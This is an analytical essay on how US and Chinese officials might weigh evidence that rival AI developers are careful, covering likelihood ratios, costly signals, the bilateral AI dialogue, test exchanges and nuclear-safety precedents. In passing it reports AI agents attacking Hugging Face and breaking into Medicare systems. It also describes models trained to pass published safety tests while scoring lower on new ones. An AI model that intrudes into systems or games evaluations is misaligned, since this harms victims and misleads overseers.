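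Suppose a second official thinks that careless developers, wanting to look good, would delay releases, publish frameworks and report accidents just as often as careful ones. Every ratio is then 1, so after ten good acts this official still thinks there is a 30% chance that the developer is careful. This is how the inherent bad faith model makes learning impossible. The arithmetic is correct, so the only way to argue with this official is to dispute the claim about careless developers. Researchers could investigate that claim by finding out how many developers whose carelessness later came to light had delayed a release after a failed test.

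People can also learn too much, by counting the same evidence several times. The ratio for a second report, once the official has read a first one, is

LR(second) = P(second | first, careful) / P(second | first, careless)

A newspaper that copies another will print the story whether or not the developer is careful, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Three newspapers that all rely on one company's statement about a delay should leave the official at 81%. Counting them separately would give 99.8%.

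News reports about the US and Chinese governments are easy to mistake for independent evidence when they share a source. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* all reported an agreement to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. All three relied on one television interview with Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary. VOA adds that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

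### Costly signals

The delayed release in the example is strong evidence because few careless developers would accept one. The political scientist James Fearon described two ways of sending such a costly signal in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). Leaders can sink costs by paying for something upfront, such as mobilising troops, whether or not a war follows. They can also tie their hands by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. In Fearon's model, leaders did better on average by tying their hands, but this also carried a greater risk of war.

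An AI developer can show rivals that it takes safety seriously by using a fifth of its computing power for monitoring, which leaves less for other work, or by promising to pause at a certain level of danger. The promise is good evidence only if breaking it would hurt the developer. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened promises of this kind, which suggests that they expected to survive the criticism.

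Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They added two kinds of cost to Fearon's. Instalment costs are spread over time, as when a developer agrees to report on its models every year. Reducible costs come at the start but shrink if the developer behaves well. For example, a developer that spends money on making a model easier to interpret might recover it later by finding faults more quickly.

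"Decoding Intentions", a 2023 paper co-written by Helen Toner, describes Anthropic's decision in 2022 to hold back its chatbot, Claude, rather than start a rush to release such products, as a costly signal of restraint. The paper argues that OpenAI's detailed system card for GPT-4 was a less effective signal because the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed it. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so the comparison favored a rival of her own organization. But Anthropic was a small company and may also have had practical reasons to wait.

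A little algebra shows when an act can separate careful developers from careless ones. Let c be what the act costs, b what the developer gains by being thought careful, and h the value a careful developer puts on the danger it avoids. If a careless developer puts no value on that danger, only the careful one will act when

b < c < b + h

Suppose a delay costs $10 million, a good reputation is worth $4 million, and a careful developer values the avoided danger at $8 million. Only the careful developer delays. If an accident elsewhere frightens customers and raises the value of a good reputation to $11 million, the careless developer will delay too. So an act can stop being evidence of care even when its cost stays the same.

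In his work on reassurance, Kydd adds that what a state gives up matters. He used the end of the Cold War as an example. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return.

The Soviet Union really was short of money, and a sceptic could have explained Gorbachev's policy that way, as Dulles had explained earlier changes in Soviet policy. But Gorbachev also promised to withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with the units that helped armies cross rivers. A hostile government that only wanted to save money would have kept the forces most useful for an attack. The equivalent question about an AI developer is whether it gave up something a careless developer would especially want to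 keep, such as an early release of its strongest model.

### Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages and spent an extra two weeks on safety testing. Watching a model in limited use before publishing its weights is sensible, because published weights can't be recalled. It is also good business, because the company can sell access to the model before giving it away. Z.ai may also have needed the two weeks to fix ordinary faults, and a company that calls its model dangerous enough to need more tests is advertising the model's capabilities. An official might have asked for the delay, though there is no public evidence of this.

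Z.ai didn't announce that the model had failed a test, so this delay should get a lower ratio than the one in the table. If 30 in 100 careful developers and 15 in 100 careless ones would have delayed a release like this, the ratio is 2, and the official's estimate that Z.ai is careful rises from 30% to 46%. Z.ai could have made the delay stronger evidence by publishing what it found in those two weeks and what it changed. That would also help explain why GLM-5.3 later refused none of the offensive tasks in Irregular's tests.

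Moonshot has limited how people can use its models for cybersecurity. State orders are a serious alternative explanation, because China's commerce ministry has proposed an export ban. A careless company that expects such a ban has as much reason to comply as a careful one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The dates of Moonshot's decisions would help, because the limits are better evidence of care if it settled on them before it knew of the ministry's plans than if it acted afterwards.

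It also matters whether Moonshot gives up anything by setting the limits. Rules in a licence involve little sacrifice, since a hacker who has downloaded the weights can ignore them. Moonshot would give up much more by turning away paying customers who want help with hacking, or by holding back the weights of a model because it hacks too well.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because the model did badly in internal safety tests, is the closest match to the delayed release in the table. Commercial timing could explain part of the decision. GPT-6 Astra had come out only in September, so OpenAI already had a new flagship to sell and had less to lose by waiting than a company with an old one.

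Fear of another scandal is a more serious alternative explanation. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stood to lose a great deal from a second accident, so even a careless company might have waited. A government order seems less likely because the Trump administration was refusing to slow AI down, though it had ordered Anthropic to suspend a model in June. The public knows the reason for the decision only from a single report in *The Wall Street Journal*, which other outlets repeated.

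If 10 in 100 careless developers would have shelved the model in those circumstances, instead of 3, the ratio falls from 10 to 3. An official in Beijing who began at 30% should then rise to 56%, a substantial change and a larger one than Z.ai's delay should produce in Washington. The difference comes from the reported test failure, not OpenAI's nationality. A Chinese company that shelved its best model for the same reason would deserve at least as much credit.

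### The dialogue and the incident channel

Governments can also get better evidence by arranging talks. The United States and China held talks on AI in May 2024 and agreed later that year on human control over nuclear weapons. They then had no formal discussion of AI risks for about two years. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from Concordia's newsletter, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but the first had only just taken place when Roytburg (2026) reported on it in late September, in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

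At their summit in Washington that month, the leaders agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions, which are almost the same except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where China's State Council writes "AI". The White House also said the two sides had agreed to use its term.

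Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that one likely trigger was an AI agent getting into websites in either country without permission. But each government would first need a system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. Then the two would have to agree on a threshold, and probably assign technical staff to the work.

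China already has such a rule for serious cybersecurity incidents. The United States has no comparable federal law for AI accidents, so the US government might have nothing to pass on. A hotline to Beijing would not have made OpenAI tell Australia about the Medicare break-in sooner.

The channel would be most useful for preventing a mistaken response to an accident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wondered how either government would convince the other that agents in its infrastructure were not part of a deliberate attack. If the two sides had already exchanged honest warnings about smaller accidents, a denial would be easier to believe.

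Such warnings could also be costly signals. Suppose that Beijing told Washington about a Chinese AI agent in an American company's computers before the company had noticed. Beijing would be admitting something it could probably have hidden, and showing that someone in China had been monitoring the agent. A warning sent after the victim had traced the attack would reveal much less.

The November round produced little that an outsider could use as evidence. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had explained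 what these would be, when they would be negotiated or how they would apply. Trump had also said that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Neither announcement defined an incident or named the people who would run the channel. TechRadar adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor the understanding on military AI. An American sceptic can fairly say that Xi gave up nothing with his sentence, and a Chinese sceptic can say the same of Trump's guardrails. The leaders are expected to hold a fourth meeting in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

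Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides reluctant to cooperate. He still expects talks to help each government understand the risks. That would be useful, but neither government would learn from it what the other's laboratories do.

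### Exchanging tests

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which would be more useful. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) and Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) both quote this remark. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention such an exchange.

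An exchange of methods would make it harder for a developer to say that it didn't know how to run a test. It could also provide evidence of whether the developer runs such tests. Engineers who have tested a model for help with biological weapons will know which questions confused the grader, which results they couldn't repeat and what they had to abandon, and these details are hard to invent for someone who has only read about such tests. But managers may ignore even excellent testers, so a conversation between experts is only moderate evidence about what happens before a release.

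Chinese scholars have made compatible proposals. Xiao of Tsinghua CISS has called for technical exchanges on evaluation and for exercises in which both sides work through an imaginary AI crisis, together or in parallel. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants both countries to share safety incidents and methods of testing models. She also says that China wouldn't accept a passive role in a review system that the United States alone had defined. This condition is reasonable and needn't be a way of avoiding scrutiny, since American officials would surely demand the same of a Chinese system.

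Liu Chong, a Chinese scholar, has called for shared terms for AI risks and for more disclosure by the United States. Shared terms would help with the most basic problem, which is that the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". A message about an AI *anquan* incident could refer to a model that disobeyed its developer or to one that a hacker stole. Even before they agree on terms, the two governments should write down which events they mean.

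His request for disclosure is harder to judge. American companies already publish more about their tests than Chinese companies do, but Chinese officials also depend more on such disclosure because they can't download the best American models. One-sided calls for disclosure will persuade few people on the other side. A fair exchange might give Chinese officials more detail about tests of closed American models and give American officials some of the results that Chinese companies file with regulators.

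The two governments could also recognise each other's evaluations, as countries sometimes accept foreign inspections of medicines or electrical goods. An American institute would accept a Chinese institute's results for a Chinese model without repeating every test. This would save time, but it requires each side to trust the other's testers, and neither currently has much reason to.

Joint tests could build that trust. Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAISI could separately test the same open-weight model with the same method, seal their results and open them together. Suppose each makes 200 attempts and CAISI finds that 12% succeed. If both had measured the same true rate, random variation would usually keep the difference between them within about

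1.96 × √(2 × 0.12 × 0.88 / 200) ≈ 6 percentage points

A Chinese result of 16% would fit, while one of 30% would mean the two had run the tests differently. After several such comparisons, each side would know better how far to trust the other's results for models it couldn't test itself. The network of AI safety institutes that includes Britain and the United States began similar exercises in 2024, without China.

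Agreement on an open-weight model wouldn't prove that an institute was honest about a secret one, where it has more reason to lie and less chance of being caught. The testers would also have to keep some test questions secret from the developers, who could otherwise train their models to pass. Testing a model before release requires the company to hand it over, which Shanghai AI Laboratory doesn't seem to have the authority to demand.

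### Sharing nuclear safety methods

Governments have helped rivals handle dangerous technology. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when the United States did this with nuclear weapons. One of the technologies he studied was the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops people from arming a weapon without authorisation.

American officials let the Soviet Union know about these locks in the early 1960s. In December 1962, John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described such precautions in a public speech, in the hope that the Soviets would take similar ones. The Cuban missile crisis had ended only weeks earlier, so the two governments trusted each other very little, but the United States still had good reason to want Soviet weapons locked.

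In the 1990s China asked for information to help it develop its own locks. The Clinton administration refused because it feared the information would reveal too much about the design of American warheads. Relations with China were much better than relations with the Soviet Union had been in 1962, so hostility can't explain why the United States shared with the Soviet Union but not with China.

Ding's explanation is based on how complex the technology is. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech. A more complex safety system depends on knowledge that engineers can't easily write down, so they have to work together closely, and every meeting is a chance to learn about the weapon as well as its safety system. That kind of sharing requires trust between the scientists. American and Russian weapons laboratories built some of that trust after the Cold War, when they worked together to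 protect nuclear materials.

Cooperation with China has been less steady. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that when nuclear cooperation began after the political opening of the early 1970s, China was a latecomer and eager to learn. American and Chinese laboratories worked together on nuclear security in the 1990s, until accusations of Chinese spying ended this work. The two countries opened a joint centre for nuclear security near Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), an American non-profit, says that rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear security, although experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

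A government could explain how to cut a test environment off from the internet, when to run monitors and what to put in an incident report without making its rival's models much more capable. OpenAI has already published many such lessons from the Hugging Face attack. But a developer that is ahead will hesitate to share its alignment training methods, because training a model to respect limits also makes it follow instructions better, which customers pay for.

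Sharing can reduce the danger even if it reveals nothing about how careful the rival is, but it may reveal something. A government that asks for help with a safety problem probably has someone who is worried about it, though it may also hope to learn about the technology. Nobody in Washington could tell which motive was behind the Chinese request for locks, and by refusing, the United States gave up a chance to see whether China would have used them.

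### Evidence that should strengthen the presumption

The worst evidence about a developer would show that it knew about a danger, could have dealt with it and released the model unchanged, such as an internal message in which a manager overruled a failed test. If 2 in 100 careful developers would ever produce such a message, and 20 in 100 careless ones, the ratio is 0.1, and the official's belief that the developer is careful falls from 30% to 4%. A forged message could have the same effect, so the origin of any such message would need checking.

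A hidden accident that someone else uncovers is nearly as bad. With the ratio of about 0.18 from the earlier example, the official's estimate would fall from 30% to 7%. A second accident of the same kind is worse than the first, because the developer can no longer say that the weakness was unknown.

Testers could also look for models trained to pass published safety tests. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in a published test but only 60% of new requests that are just as harmful and no better disguised. The developer may have trained it on the answers and reported the higher score as proof of safety. The gap could also be innocent, because published questions often end up in training data by accident. But that would not excuse a developer that knew about the gap and still advertised the result.

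Refusing inspection is harder to interpret, since a careful company may turn away foreign testers to protect its secrets or because its government forbids their access. A refusal is more suspicious if the company was offered terms that let it choose a tester from a neutral country, keep the weights on its own computers and disclose only whether the model passed. Few companies have been offered such terms, so at present it would be unfair to treat a refusal as evidence against them.

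Speeches about winning, a country's record of industrial disasters and one poor jailbreak score shouldn't change the official's view much, because a developer can be careful despite all three. An official in Beijing should apply the same rules to OpenAI. The warnings OpenAI overlooked before the Hugging Face attack count against it, and they would count much more if it overlooked similar ones again.

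Evidence that one developer is careful doesn't show that all of a country's developers are, and this is as true of the United States as of its rivals. If a country has ten leading developers and each independently has an 81% chance of being careful, the chance that all ten are is 0.81¹⁰, or about 12%. A government that worries about accidents in another country has to consider the least careful developer there, unless the other government makes every company meet the same standard.

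### Hedging against a careless rival

A government may never get enough evidence to decide whether a rival is cutting corners. It can still prepare for a careless rival without skipping its own safety work. The best preparations reduce the damage from an accident no matter who causes it. They include fixing flaws in the software that hospitals and power companies use, screening orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can easily buy the parts of a dangerous virus, and making sure critical systems can run without the internet.

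Take the earlier case in which either country's system could cause a disaster, with a risk of 10% from the state's own and 40% from the rival's, or 46% in total. If defences stopped half the disasters from either source, the total would be

1 − (1 − 0.05)(1 − 0.20) = 24%

If the rival turned out to be careful, with a risk of 10%, the same defences would lower the total risk from 19% to about 10%. So the state doesn't need to know how careful the rival is before it pays for them. The assumption that defences halve the risk is optimistic, and defences against hacking would do little against a new pathogen, but even weaker defences would help whether or not the rival is careful.

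According to The Straits Times, Bessent thinks an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. A lead can help if it lets defenders find flaws before attackers do, but it won't protect a hospital that never installs the fixes, and it doesn't make the Chinese models safer.

The source of a country's lead also matters. A country can gain time by building more data centres, or by denying its rival advanced chips, without dropping any safety tests. But a laboratory left short of computing power by chip restrictions has more reason to economise on tests. The restrictions may also reduce cooperation. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions three days before Trump met Xi, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures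 in the same week.

A state that fears falling behind can also speed up its safety work. Much of the delay before a release comes from waiting for specialists, computing time or a decision. The state could pay for more testers, lend them computers and let them start on unfinished versions of a model, so that a six-week test took three weeks. This would save as much time as skipping half the test, and the state would still find out whether the model was dangerous.
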